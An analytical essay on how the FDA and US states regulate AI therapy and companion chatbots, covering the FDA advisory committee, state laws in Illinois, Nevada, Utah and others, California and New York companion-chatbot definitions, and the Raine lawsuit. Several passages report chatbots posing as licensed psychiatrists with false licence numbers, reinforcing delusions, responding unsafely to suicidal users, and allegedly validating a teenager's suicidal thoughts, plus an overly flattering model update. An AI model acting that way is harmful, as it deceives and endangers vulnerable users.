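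Regulators could borrow from medical licensing, which doesn't test doctors on every case they will ever see. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 floats a "competency-based assessment", which MedTech Dive describes as modelled on the exams, supervision and public reporting that doctors undergo. This suits a chatbot better than a list of permitted outputs. But it assumes that performance on a sample of cases predicts performance on the rest, and there is more reason to doubt this for language models than for doctors.

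### The FDA's hypothetical therapist

On 6 November 2025 the FDA put the problem to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by excluding broadly available AI tools and limiting the meeting to devices whose makers intend them to diagnose, treat or prevent mental-health conditions.

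FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the case the committee members had to consider. A patient with major depressive disorder has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a language-model device that imitates conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The device is for adults aged 22 and over who aren't in therapy. The agency asked about the device's benefits and risks, the evidence it should need before sale, and the monitoring and labelling it should have afterwards.

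The members saw benefits, especially for people in rural or poorly served areas. Their worries included missed signs of self-harm, invented advice, dependence, and changes in the model's behaviour over time. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly because substance use or metabolic illness can look like depression. They also wanted the clinician to agree a plan in case symptoms got worse. In trials, they wanted measures of how often the device missed a safety problem and how well patients functioned, as well as scores on a depression questionnaire.

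The committee was sceptical of trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list. This is sensible, since people who have just been given something may improve for reasons unrelated to its content. The same concern applies to the best-known evidence in the field, a randomised trial that Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described to the meeting. In that trial, the generative chatbot Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list.

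The FDA then asked about a manufacturer that wanted to widen its product's use in three steps:

1. The company sells the device without prescription to people who already have a diagnosis of depression.
2. The device diagnoses and treats depression by itself, in people who have never seen a professional about it.
3. The device does the same for several conditions related to sadness.

The members thought all three were much riskier than the prescribed version. They would consider the first only for mild depression. The second would require the software to judge severity, detect suicidal intent and rule out other illnesses, which they thought current systems could not do reliably. They considered the third the riskiest, partly because poorer patients might end up with bots while others were treated by people. Extending any of this to patients aged 21 and under would need a much higher standard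 of evidence, and the members were strongly uncomfortable with non-prescription use at that age.

A general assistant that someone uses for emotional support looks a lot like the third step. It requires no prescription or prior diagnosis, it will discuss any condition, and many of its users are young. Unlike a product at that step, it isn't presented by its maker as a treatment. This difference matters for the law and for what users expect, but it does little to help the software recognise a suicidal user. The committee had no occasion to apply its advice to such products.

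The FDA minutes record that two researchers speaking as members of the public, Agnew and Ong, presented evidence of language models reinforcing delusions and responding unsafely to prompts about suicide. They also said that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Another public speaker, Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, asked the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices. That would bring companion apps under device law because of their role in users' lives, whatever their makers claim, which goes well beyond the current reading of intended use.

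### Authorisations and policy since the meeting

The FDA had authorised no generative AI device for a mental-health condition when the committee met. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page from an app company, found that this was still true on 29 September 2026, when the agency's list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 authorisations. The FDA does authorise narrower software. Moen reports that in July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription program that is not conversational AI, for some symptoms of schizophrenia.

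Sources differ on whether the agency has authorised any generative AI device. The US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that it had not. The law firm Steptoe describes a first patient-facing language model that passed review because it was kept out of the decisions, and the consultancy Innolitics describes a cleared product, UpDoc, whose voice agent talks to patients but has a limited role. These accounts are compatible if the department doesn't count a device as generative when the language model only handles the conversation. This precedent is of little use to therapy chatbots because they deliver treatment through conversation.

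The August 2026 discussion paper also left open which generative functions are devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. Under the paper's approach, the device manufacturer would evaluate the finished product and could draw on confidential files that model developers voluntarily give the FDA. The accompanying FDA web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not draft guidance and doesn't address whether the agency already has the legal powers it would need.

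Industry wants the boundary to stay where it is. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to make clear that "device" excludes software functions outside the statutory definition. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that by early November the agency had received hundreds of comments and was still planning its policy. The FDA lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental-health treatments among its planned documents, but this would presumably help mainly companies that already accept that they make a device.

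The most concrete change is a pilot called TEMPO, which allows some unauthorised devices onto the market under supervision. Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a product must meet the definition of a device, work alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, and pose no potential for serious risk. The FDA then agrees not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while the company collects data. It expects the company to apply for authorisation eventually, and the exemption covers only care under a particular Medicare payment scheme.

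In August 2026 the FDA admitted Limbic, a London company whose service, Unpacked, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. MedTech Dive reports that a clinician oversees the service, which is for people with anxiety or depression. The FDA admitted SonderMind at the same time, with an app for use alongside therapy or medication. SonderMind warns against its use by people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

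Limbic's admission suggests that the FDA thinks an AI can conduct therapy without potential for serious risk, given the right patients and supervision. This is close to the committee's advice to start with clinician oversight. It is also a much smaller experiment than the current use of general assistants for mental health support, where no one is collecting outcomes for the agency.

### Woebot, Ash and ChatGPT Health

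Woebot was an early attempt to take a mental-health chatbot through medical device regulation. The psychologist Alison Darcy launched it in 2017 to teach techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. People wrote most of its replies in advance, so its makers could check what it would tell users. In 2021 the FDA granted a Woebot product for postpartum depression a breakthrough designation, which gives a company closer contact with reviewers and faster review but doesn't permit it to sell the product.

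The company closed its app on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Darcy told the health news site STAT that it closed largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. Darcy complained that AI was moving faster than the regulators. Woebot could have replaced its scripts with a language model, but there was no established way to get such a product authorised, and users could already have freer conversations with ChatGPT.

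This account of Woebot's closure comes from its founder, and regulation was probably not the whole cause. Pear Therapeutics got FDA authorisation for its addiction apps but still went bankrupt in 2023 because too few insurers paid for them. Woebot's closure supports the claim that regulation added a heavy cost in a weak market more than the claim that the company would have prospered without it.

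Slingshot AI, by contrast, offers its app Ash as a wellness product for stress and relationship difficulties. Its representative, the psychologist Thomas Hull, told the FDA committee that existing rules had proved effective for low-risk tools and that generative wellness products should not face overly prescriptive new ones. When committee member John Torous asked how the company separates wellness from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated notices, before and during use, that Ash cannot diagnose and that users should combine it with professional care.

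Such notices may inform users, but they are weak evidence of who uses the app. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the same meeting that the categories overlap and that vulnerable people can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a warning to seek it. The critics seem right on this point, since a user may begin with a quarrel at work and mention suicide three weeks later without any change in the app's store category.

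General assistants have moved closer to medicine. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and data from wellness apps. The company suggested using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments and plan diet or exercise. It said the feature was designed to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health.

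The disclaimer helps OpenAI under the intended-use rule, but the design is some evidence against it, because a company that invites users to add blood test results should expect them to ask what is wrong with them. Some of the suggested uses are clearly low-risk, such as organising records or listing questions for a doctor. Explaining one patient's abnormal result is harder to separate from diagnosis, and neither the wellness exclusion nor the exclusion for professional decision support fits it well. In WHOOP's case, the FDA refused to let a disclaimer outweigh a feature's apparent function, though it later gave up much of that position.

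*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the resulting mismatch between disclaimers against using general models for clinical decisions and the public's increasing use of them for that purpose. These disclaimers are even harder to apply to mental health. Users can tell a request for a diagnosis from a request for a recipe, but a supportive conversation can gradually become therapy without anyone asking for treatment.

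### Does the rule punish testing?

Suppose two companies release the same chatbot. The first advertises it as a treatment for depression, so before selling it the company needs a quality system, a trial with a decent comparison group, and FDA authorisation. Changing the underlying model later may require a new submission, unless the FDA has already approved a plan for that kind of change. The second company advertises the chatbot as someone to talk to. If the FDA accepts that it is a wellness product, the company can skip the trial and change the model at any time.

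Tying regulation to medical claims can discourage companies from looking for evidence. A trial in depressed patients is expensive, and promoting the result counts as a medical claim that brings regulation. Jacobson told the FDA committee that early versions of Therabot trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts were unsafe or ineffective, so the team had experts write the training material by hand. Staff also monitored every message during the trial. A company that makes no medical claim can skip these steps and still reach more people.

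Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

Defenders of the rule reply that the first company benefits because it may tell depressed people that its product treats depression, and it has a better chance of being paid. Bradley Karlin of the federal research agency ARPA-H told the FDA committee that insurers' coverage currently favours authorised prescription software and excludes fully standalone conversational tools. The TEMPO companies can be paid through Medicare. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said that a company may also use its FDA authorisation to avoid responsibility when an injured customer seeks redress.

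The reply is partly right, but these rewards matter most to companies that sell to doctors and insurers. They matter little to a company that relies on subscriptions, and less to the maker of a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Pear's bankruptcy also suggests that authorisation does not guarantee payment.

A better defence is that a company should have to run efficacy trials if it promises to treat an illness, and not otherwise. Nobody needs a randomised trial to sell a diary or a book of consolation. This justifies most of what the first company has to do, but it doesn't justify exempting the second from checking how its chatbot responds to suicidal users, because a bad response is dangerous whether or not the company has promised a cure. A legislature could require proof of benefit from companies that claim one, and basic safety testing from every operator whose chatbot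 people use for emotional support. The safety requirement would need its own definition of the products it covers, and it would be hard to define "used for emotional support" without including every general assistant.

At the committee meeting, Andy Molnar, who has worked in digital health policy, proposed a smaller step. He wanted clear labels stating a tool's intended use, evidence and limitations, with more disclosure where the risk is higher. Buyers could then at least tell the two companies apart, because one would have nothing to list as evidence. Labels would help less when someone opens a general assistant for help with a spreadsheet and ends up talking about a divorce.

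Some companies that make no medical claim already face lawsuits and inquiries under other laws. Steptoe reports that a dozen product-liability cases over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental-health harms are now before one court in San Francisco, and that the Federal Trade Commission has demanded information from seven companies that offer companion chatbots. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, which hosts chatbots with invented personalities, for practising medicine without a licence. The state alleges that bots on the site posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number.

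## Illinois, Nevada and Utah: laws on AI therapy

Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI relies on licensing law, which states have long used to control who may practise medicine or therapy. In 2025 Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed laws specifically on AI in mental health. An app that the FDA leaves alone as a wellness product can still break these laws.

| | Illinois HB 1806 | Nevada AB 406 | Utah HB 452 |
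|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | Nobody may present AI as a provider of mental-health care, or program it specifically to be one | Mental-health chatbots must follow rules on disclosure, data and advertising |
| Exclusions | Religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy | Self-help products that don't purport to be professional care, and office software for providers | Software that only gives scripted output, or only connects users with a human therapist |
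| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per violation | $2,500 per violation |
| Enforcer | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | Division of Consumer Protection |

None of the three gives users a right to sue, according to Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*.

### Illinois: who may provide therapy

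Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) took effect in August 2025. It forbids any person or company to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health.

"Improve" is a very broad word, since a meditation course is also meant to improve mental health. The law's scope therefore depends largely on its exclusions, most of which a chatbot company cannot use. Peer support must come from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or addiction, and religious counselling must come from clergy or other religious leaders. A company could still try to rely on the exemption for self-help materials and educational resources that do not "purport to offer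 therapy". The Illinois law is mainly about who provides a service, but whether it covers a software product may depend on how the company describes it.

The act also restricts how licensed professionals use AI. A therapist may use it for billing, scheduling, and support tasks such as keeping notes. A therapist who records or transcribes sessions must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's consent. Ticking a box under general terms of use isn't enough. The therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions, or produce treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed.

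Illinois also bars AI from "therapeutic communication" with a therapist's clients, which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. The strictest rules therefore apply to therapists, the people best placed to supervise the software. A therapist apparently can't give a client a chatbot for practising exercises between sessions, although the client is free to use ChatGPT at home.

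### Nevada: what a company may claim

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) took effect on 1 July 2025. It bars anyone who operates or provides an AI system from indicating, "explicitly or implicitly", that the system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care. They also may not present the system, or an avatar within it, as a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor.

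A separate clause on design bars companies from offering a system "specifically programmed to provide a service or experience" that would count as professional care if a human provided it. This prevents a company from building an AI therapist and avoiding the law by not calling it one. The system prompt and fine-tuning data could also be evidence, because they show what the company programmed the system to do.

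Under Nevada's law, a company is responsible for its chatbot's own claims only if it "knowingly" causes or programs the system to make them. This matters for role-playing sites, where users write many of the characters. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, describes a test in which chatbots on five such sites or companion apps each gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. The reporter used a ready-made doctor character where possible and otherwise typed a description to create one. Nevada would have an easier case against a site that supplied the doctor itself. A site that knows its users have created fake psychiatrists and leaves them running might still struggle to argue that it did not act knowingly.

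Nevada is stricter than Illinois with mental-health professionals. In Nevada, they may use AI only for administrative support, not in direct care, and must check any session notes it produces. Their licensing boards can discipline them for violations. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental-health work of school counsellors, psychologists or social workers.

### Utah: what a reasonable person would believe

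Utah's law, codified in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), has applied since 7 May 2025. It defines a *mental health chatbot* as one that uses generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist, and whose supplier represents, or "a reasonable person would believe", that it can provide therapy or help a user "manage or treat mental health conditions".

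The supplier's silence about a product's purpose therefore doesn't determine whether the definition covers it, though it often would under a test of stated purpose. The definition excludes scripted software, so it probably wouldn't have covered Woebot, whose replies were largely pre-written.

Utah allows a chatbot that meets the definition to operate, but the supplier must make it disclose that it is AI before the user first gets access, after any gap in use of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell users' messages or health information, and may share them only in limited cases. It must label any advertisement in the conversation and may not use what users type to choose advertisements for other products.

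The summary of the Utah Legislature's enacted *H.B. 452* (2025) also mentions rebuttable presumptions for suppliers that meet the bill's requirements for a written policy. Moen describes the benefit as an affirmative defence for companies that file a safety policy. Either way, the state rewards safety planning but doesn't seem to require it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* traces the law partly to an earlier agreement between the state's AI office and the provider of a mental-health chatbot for students, under a programme for supervised experiments. This earlier experience may help to explain why Utah chose conditions over a ban.

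### A conversation about panic attacks

Suppose a user tells a general assistant that whenever their train stops in a tunnel, their heart pounds and they feel they are dying. The assistant explains how fear of the symptoms can make them worse. It asks the user to write down what they expect to happen and compare that with what actually happens, then helps them plan a series of short train journeys. A cognitive-behavioural therapist might set the same exercises. The operator sells the assistant for general use and has never advertised it for therapy.

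Nevada's law probably doesn't reach this conversation, because the operator hasn't claimed to provide professional care or programmed the assistant specifically to provide it. The exercises matter little. If the operator had told the assistant to introduce itself as a counsellor, that claim would be illegal even with the same exercises. A dedicated anxiety mode, with its own instructions and training, would also give the state much better evidence under the design clause.

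The answer in Illinois is less certain because the content of the exchange fits the definition of therapy rather well. The exercises are meant to improve the user's mental health and arguably to treat a panic disorder. The operator would reply that it never offered therapy and the assistant only supplied self-help material. A printed workbook with these exercises would clearly qualify for the self-help exclusion, but a plan built around one person's train journeys looks less like self-help material.

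Commentators disagree about whether these laws cover general-purpose chatbots. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) reported that many of the 2025 laws don't cover chatbots such as ChatGPT, which companies don't explicitly market for therapy. *Illinois follows Nevada, prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* reads both states' bans as covering therapy from general-purpose models too. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, calls ChatGPT a regulatory blind spot where the law's application is unclear. The narrower reading of the Illinois act seems better, because the act's reference to services "provided to" improve mental health suggests a purpose, and its self-help exclusion depends on what the material purports to be. But the act isn't expressly limited to products marketed as therapy, so the department could try the wider reading.

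Under Utah's law, what the user would likely believe matters most. The exchange resembles a therapy session, and a reasonable person who had just received a workable plan might well believe that the assistant can help people manage panic attacks. On that view, a general assistant is a mental health chatbot whatever its operator calls it. The operator's best reply is that the statute defines a technology rather than a single conversation, and a person who mostly uses the assistant for recipes and spreadsheets may not think of it as a mental health tool.

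Even if the operator lost that argument, Utah law would allow the conversation to continue. The assistant would have to disclose that it is AI, and the operator could not use the story about the train to sell the user a meditation course. This limit on advertising could be expensive for an operator that relies on targeted ads.

The result could change if the operator advertised the assistant as "therapy for panic attacks". The assistant would then meet Utah's definition without any need to argue about reasonable belief, lose the self-help exclusion in Illinois, and break Nevada's rule on representations.

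### How companies responded

Slingshot AI withdrew its app Ash from Illinois. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported in August that people in the state could no longer set up a profile, and Rinehart quotes the company's notice: "we've decided not to operate in Illinois." By autumn the company was using the app to urge Illinois users to email their legislators, saying that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

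Ash was easy to challenge under the Illinois act because its marketing called it the "first AI designed for therapy". Three months later, the company presented Ash to the FDA's advisers as a wellness product, which is hard to reconcile with that marketing. Axios reported that the law does not ban wellness apps like Calm, a meditation app.

Earkick stayed available in Illinois but changed how it described its chatbot, a cartoon panda. The company at first avoided calling it a therapist. According to the Associated Press story in Newsday, it adopted the word after users did so in reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025 it dropped the therapy terms, and its website replaced "Your empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care". Karin Andrea Stephan, its chief executive, called the Illinois law "very muddy" and maintained that the app doesn't diagnose.

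Whether this was definitional evasion depends on the state. Nevada prohibits calling a chatbot a counsellor, so removing the word is partly compliance. In Illinois, the new wording helps Earkick argue that it offers self-help, even if its panda chatbot talks to users as before. The wording would help much less in Utah, where a reasonable person could still believe that the app treats anxiety.

News outlets do not appear to have reported any penalty under the Illinois act by November 2026. The better-known public actions against chatbots posing as therapists use other laws. Illinois, for example, was among several states that investigated Character.AI after a wrongful-death lawsuit in 2024. When the company went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in its bankruptcy case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI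 Bankruptcy* (2026). The announcement mentions characters that present themselves as psychologists and therapists, but it describes potential violations of consumer protection and privacy laws.

### Later state laws

Counts of the later laws differ because the laws do different things. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont, Colorado and Tennessee. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts at least eight laws devoted to mental-health bots, including Utah's and one in Delaware. California's bill, as its author intended it, would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). Moen lists it as vetoed.

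Tennessee's law restricts only claims about AI systems. From July 2026, developers and deployers may not advertise or present an AI system as a "qualified mental health professional", or as able to do the work of one. The law is less than a page long but lets private parties sue (LexBlog, 2026). If the operator made no such claim, the conversation about panic attacks would be lawful there, however closely it resembled therapy.

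The relevant Delaware measure is probably the General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191*, which concerns medical licences in general. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the bill bars AI from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, and from using those titles. A chatbot calling itself a psychiatrist would presumably break this rule, because psychiatrists are physicians. The summary doesn't list "therapist" among the titles.

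Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont followed Illinois in restricting the service itself, but they changed the test or added exceptions:

- **Maine** prohibits offering therapy through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Orrick report exceptions for approved research and for products authorised by the federal health department or its Medicare agency. A violation may count as an unfair trade practice. A statement supporting the bill, published by the Maine Legislature, explained that the ban refers specifically to AI therapy apps of the kind found in an app store.
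- **Rhode Island** dropped "improve" from the definition of therapy, leaving services to "diagnose or treat". The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) also exempts tools that the FDA has cleared, and research that an institutional review board has approved. With the client's consent, professionals may let AI communicate therapeutically with people they already treat. The act names penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, so it is unclear what a company would pay for breaking the main ban.
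- **Vermont** covers services that work through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026) defines such a decision as the final clinical determination about a diagnosis or treatment. It permits FDA-authorised products that a professional prescribes or recommends, and lets both the attorney general and private parties sue.

Vermont's "and" could matter a great deal. A general assistant that suggests exercises for panic attacks may be communicating therapeutically, but its operator could argue that the user makes the final choice. VTDigger's *What’s AI’s place in mental health care* (2026) quotes a social workers' representative who wanted to stop independent therapy bots "whether they explicitly or implicitly are providing therapeutic services", which the wording may not achieve. But Vermont has no exclusion for self-help materials,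 so an operator there cannot use the defence that would be most useful in Illinois.

Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, complained to the Associated Press that Illinois had no clear pathway for showing that an app is safe and effective. The new FDA exceptions in Rhode Island and Vermont provide such a pathway in principle, but the FDA has yet to authorise a generative chatbot that delivers therapy through conversation.

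### Is licensing a good model for chatbots?

A rule on professional titles is easy to justify. People who see "licensed psychiatrist" expect training and someone to complain to, and the false licence numbers in White's test came with neither. A regulator can check a chatbot for such claims in a few minutes, and removing them doesn't deprive users of useful advice. Existing boards also have experience deciding what counts as professional practice. According to the Maine statement, putting the AI rules within each licensing board makes clear to practitioners which uses the state permits.

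Licensing boards can take away the licence a therapist needs to work if the therapist breaks the rules. They have much less power over software companies, which don't hold licences, so Tennessee, Maine and Vermont were probably right to use consumer protection law against companies.

Banning the service is harder to defend than banning the title. Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois department, told the Associated Press that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, and that AI can't truly replicate these. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills, rejected the idea that people with serious problems should accept a bot because there are too few therapists. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association thought a chatbot built on good science, with experts involved and humans monitoring it, could help people before a crisis, but she said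 no such product was on the market.

A ban makes it less likely that anyone will offer Wright's better chatbot. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warns that Nevada could deny its residents an effective treatment. Rinehart points out that the governor of Illinois said one purpose of the act was to protect behavioural health workers' jobs. That is a reason to look closely at whom these laws exempt, though it doesn't refute the safety argument. Vermont allows unlicensed psychotherapists to practise if they are on a state roster, so it distinguishes between people and machines more than between licensed and unlicensed care.

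Ash's complaint about unregulated chatbots was self-interested but largely right about the law's effect. An Illinois resident who can't open Ash can still work through panic attacks with a general assistant. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* notes that the act doesn't penalise people for doing so. The ban also gives developers a reason to make clinical methods less prominent, even where those methods would make the product safer. It may still do some good if fewer people mistake an app for professional treatment. It isn't known whether the people Ash turned away found a therapist, switched to a general assistant or went without help.

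Utah's definition comes closest to covering unlabelled use, because it can include an assistant whose operator never mentions mental health. But the law's duties are too weak for the most serious cases, because telling a suicidal user that the chatbot is a machine doesn't make its next reply any safer. A state could combine Utah's definition with Nevada's ban on false titles and make a safety policy compulsory. Operators of general assistants would then want a more precise test of who is covered than what a reasonable person would believe.

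## California and New York: defining a companion chatbot

Under Utah's law, an operator has to guess what a reasonable person would believe about its chatbot. In 2025 California and New York tried to define a broader category, the companion chatbot, by describing the product itself. California's definition depends on what the chatbot can do, and New York's on what its makers designed it to do. In 2026 both states added much heavier duties for chatbots that minors use. California kept its 2025 definition for these duties, while New York adopted a new one that covers almost any chatbot.

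### What SB 243 covers

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by four elements:

1. It is an AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language.
2. Its responses are adaptive and human-like.
3. It is capable of meeting a user's social needs.
4. The ways it can do so include showing anthropomorphic (human-seeming) features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

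Almost every chatbot built on a language model has the first two, so the definition depends mostly on "social needs", which the statute doesn't define. A narrow reading would limit the phrase to friendship, romance and the like. A wider reading would include making someone feel less alone after they describe a bad day, which any fluent chatbot can do.

The word "including" is also ambiguous. It may introduce two requirements, in which case a chatbot without memory probably isn't a companion chatbot, or two examples of how a chatbot can meet social needs. Drafters normally use "including" for examples, but these two items are the most concrete part of the definition, and a court might be reluctant to treat them as optional.

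The California Legislature excluded three kinds of product from the definition. The first covers bots "used only" for customer service, a company's operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis "related to source information". The last phrase seems to describe tools that work on material the user supplies, such as a program that summarises contracts. The second covers characters in video games, but only if they stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. An innkeeper in a fantasy game who can discuss a player's mental health is therefore not exempt. The third covers stand-alone voice assistants such as smart speakers, unless they sustain a relationship or are likely to provoke an emotional response. This exclusion is nearly circular, since a speaker is exempt mainly if it lacks the features that would make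 it a companion chatbot.

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a draft that excluded only customer-service bots, so the other exclusions were added later. They may still not protect ordinary businesses. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a likeable hotel concierge bot that may fall outside the exclusions, just as an airline's bot that chats about a divorce may.

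SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A private plaintiff can therefore ask a court to decide whether a product meets the law's definition of a companion chatbot, without waiting for a regulator to act.

### What New York's 2025 law covers

New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, covers "AI companions". New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by using what it remembers about the user to personalise the conversation and encourage more of it, asking unprompted emotional questions that go beyond a direct reply, and keeping up a personal dialogue. The statute joins these three behaviours with "and", so a system that lacks one of them is not an AI companion. The relationship can be romantic or platonic.

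New York's law has exclusions for customer service, a business's internal use and work tools. The work-tool exclusion is much easier to meet than California's "used only" standard, because a product can be "primarily" a work tool even if some users confide in it.

New York's law mentions marketing in its exclusion but not in its definition, so a product with all three behaviours could still be covered even if the company advertises it as a diary. *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes the law more narrowly, as covering systems "marketed" as companions.

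The duties are light. According to a summary from the New York State Senate, operators must have a protocol that detects suicidal thoughts and directs users to crisis services. They must also remind users, at least once a day and during chats longer than three hours, that they are not talking to a human.

### A general assistant under both tests

Suppose a sixteen-year-old uses a general assistant for chemistry homework and one evening tells it about their parents' divorce. A week later, the student asks it about molar mass in a new chat. The assistant explains the calculation and then, because its memory carries over between chats, mentions that things sounded hard at home and asks how the student is coping.

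| Law | Element | Does the assistant meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Adaptive, human-like responses | Yes |
| SB 243 | Capable of meeting social needs | Probably, since it can console someone about a divorce |
| SB 243 | Anthropomorphic features | Yes, if it speaks as "I" and expresses concern |
| SB 243 | Able to sustain a relationship | Probably, because its memory connects the two chats |
| SB 243 | Exclusions | None applies, since people don't use it only for work |
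| New York 2025 | Designed to simulate a relationship | Disputable |
| New York 2025 | Retains information to personalise and engage | Probably, while memory is on |
| New York 2025 | Asks unprompted emotional questions | Yes in this chat |
| New York 2025 | Sustains a personal dialogue | Probably, if the student keeps confiding in it |
| New York 2025 | Exclusions | The operator can argue that it is primarily a work tool |

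SB 243 probably covers this assistant, and probably would even if the student had never mentioned the divorce, because the law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do.

New York's test depends much more on small details of the conversation. The assistant's question about home counts as unprompted because the student had only asked about chemistry. If the student had written "I'm too stressed to do this", asking what was wrong would arguably have been a direct response to the prompt. A single unprompted question may also not be enough to show that the operator designed the system to ask such questions.

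Design is hard to apply as a test to a language model. The system prompt may be evidence of what the operator wanted, as under Nevada's law, but a model can also learn during training to ask about feelings, because the people who rated its answers liked a caring tone. The operator could then say that nobody designed the behaviour. A regulator could reply that the operator tested the model, saw what it did and released it anyway. I expect that reply to succeed if the behaviour is frequent and to be hard to sustain if it is rare.

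A mental-health app sold as "wellness" fits New York's definition better than a general assistant does. An app that asks every evening how the user feels, and stores the answer, shows two of the behaviours in the definition and usually the third. Its maker also can't claim that it is a productivity tool, so the app would probably need a suicide protocol in New York.

### AB 1064 and the Raine case

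Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and advised him on methods. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so the case was a strong argument against limiting companion laws to products marketed as companions.

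The California legislature was then considering AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored. It would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours. California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, lists them:

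- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety
- maximising engagement at the expense of these safeguards.

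The bill borrowed New York's three behaviours so that the two states would have similar rules, but its exemption for work tools seems to have been stricter. According to the analysis, the bill exempted chatbots "solely" for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help, while New York's law exempts those "primarily" for the last three purposes. ChatGPT might qualify for New York's exemption as primarily a work tool, but it plainly has other uses and so would not meet the "solely" test.

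The California Legislature analysis states that the definition "embraces general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained humanlike relationships", and gives the version of ChatGPT in the Raine case as its example. The allegations fit the definition fairly well. They describe Adam confiding in ChatGPT for months, which is a continuing personal dialogue, and the quoted messages refer back to things he had told it. The least certain element is the unprompted emotional question. In one message ChatGPT answered a practical question and then offered to talk about whatever lay behind it, which goes beyond a direct reply but isn't quite a question.

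The word "version" also matters, because an update can change how a chatbot behaves. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn part of a GPT-4o update four days after release because the model had become too flattering. If a definition depends on behaviour, an update like this can bring a product under the law or take it out, even if its name and advertising stay the same.

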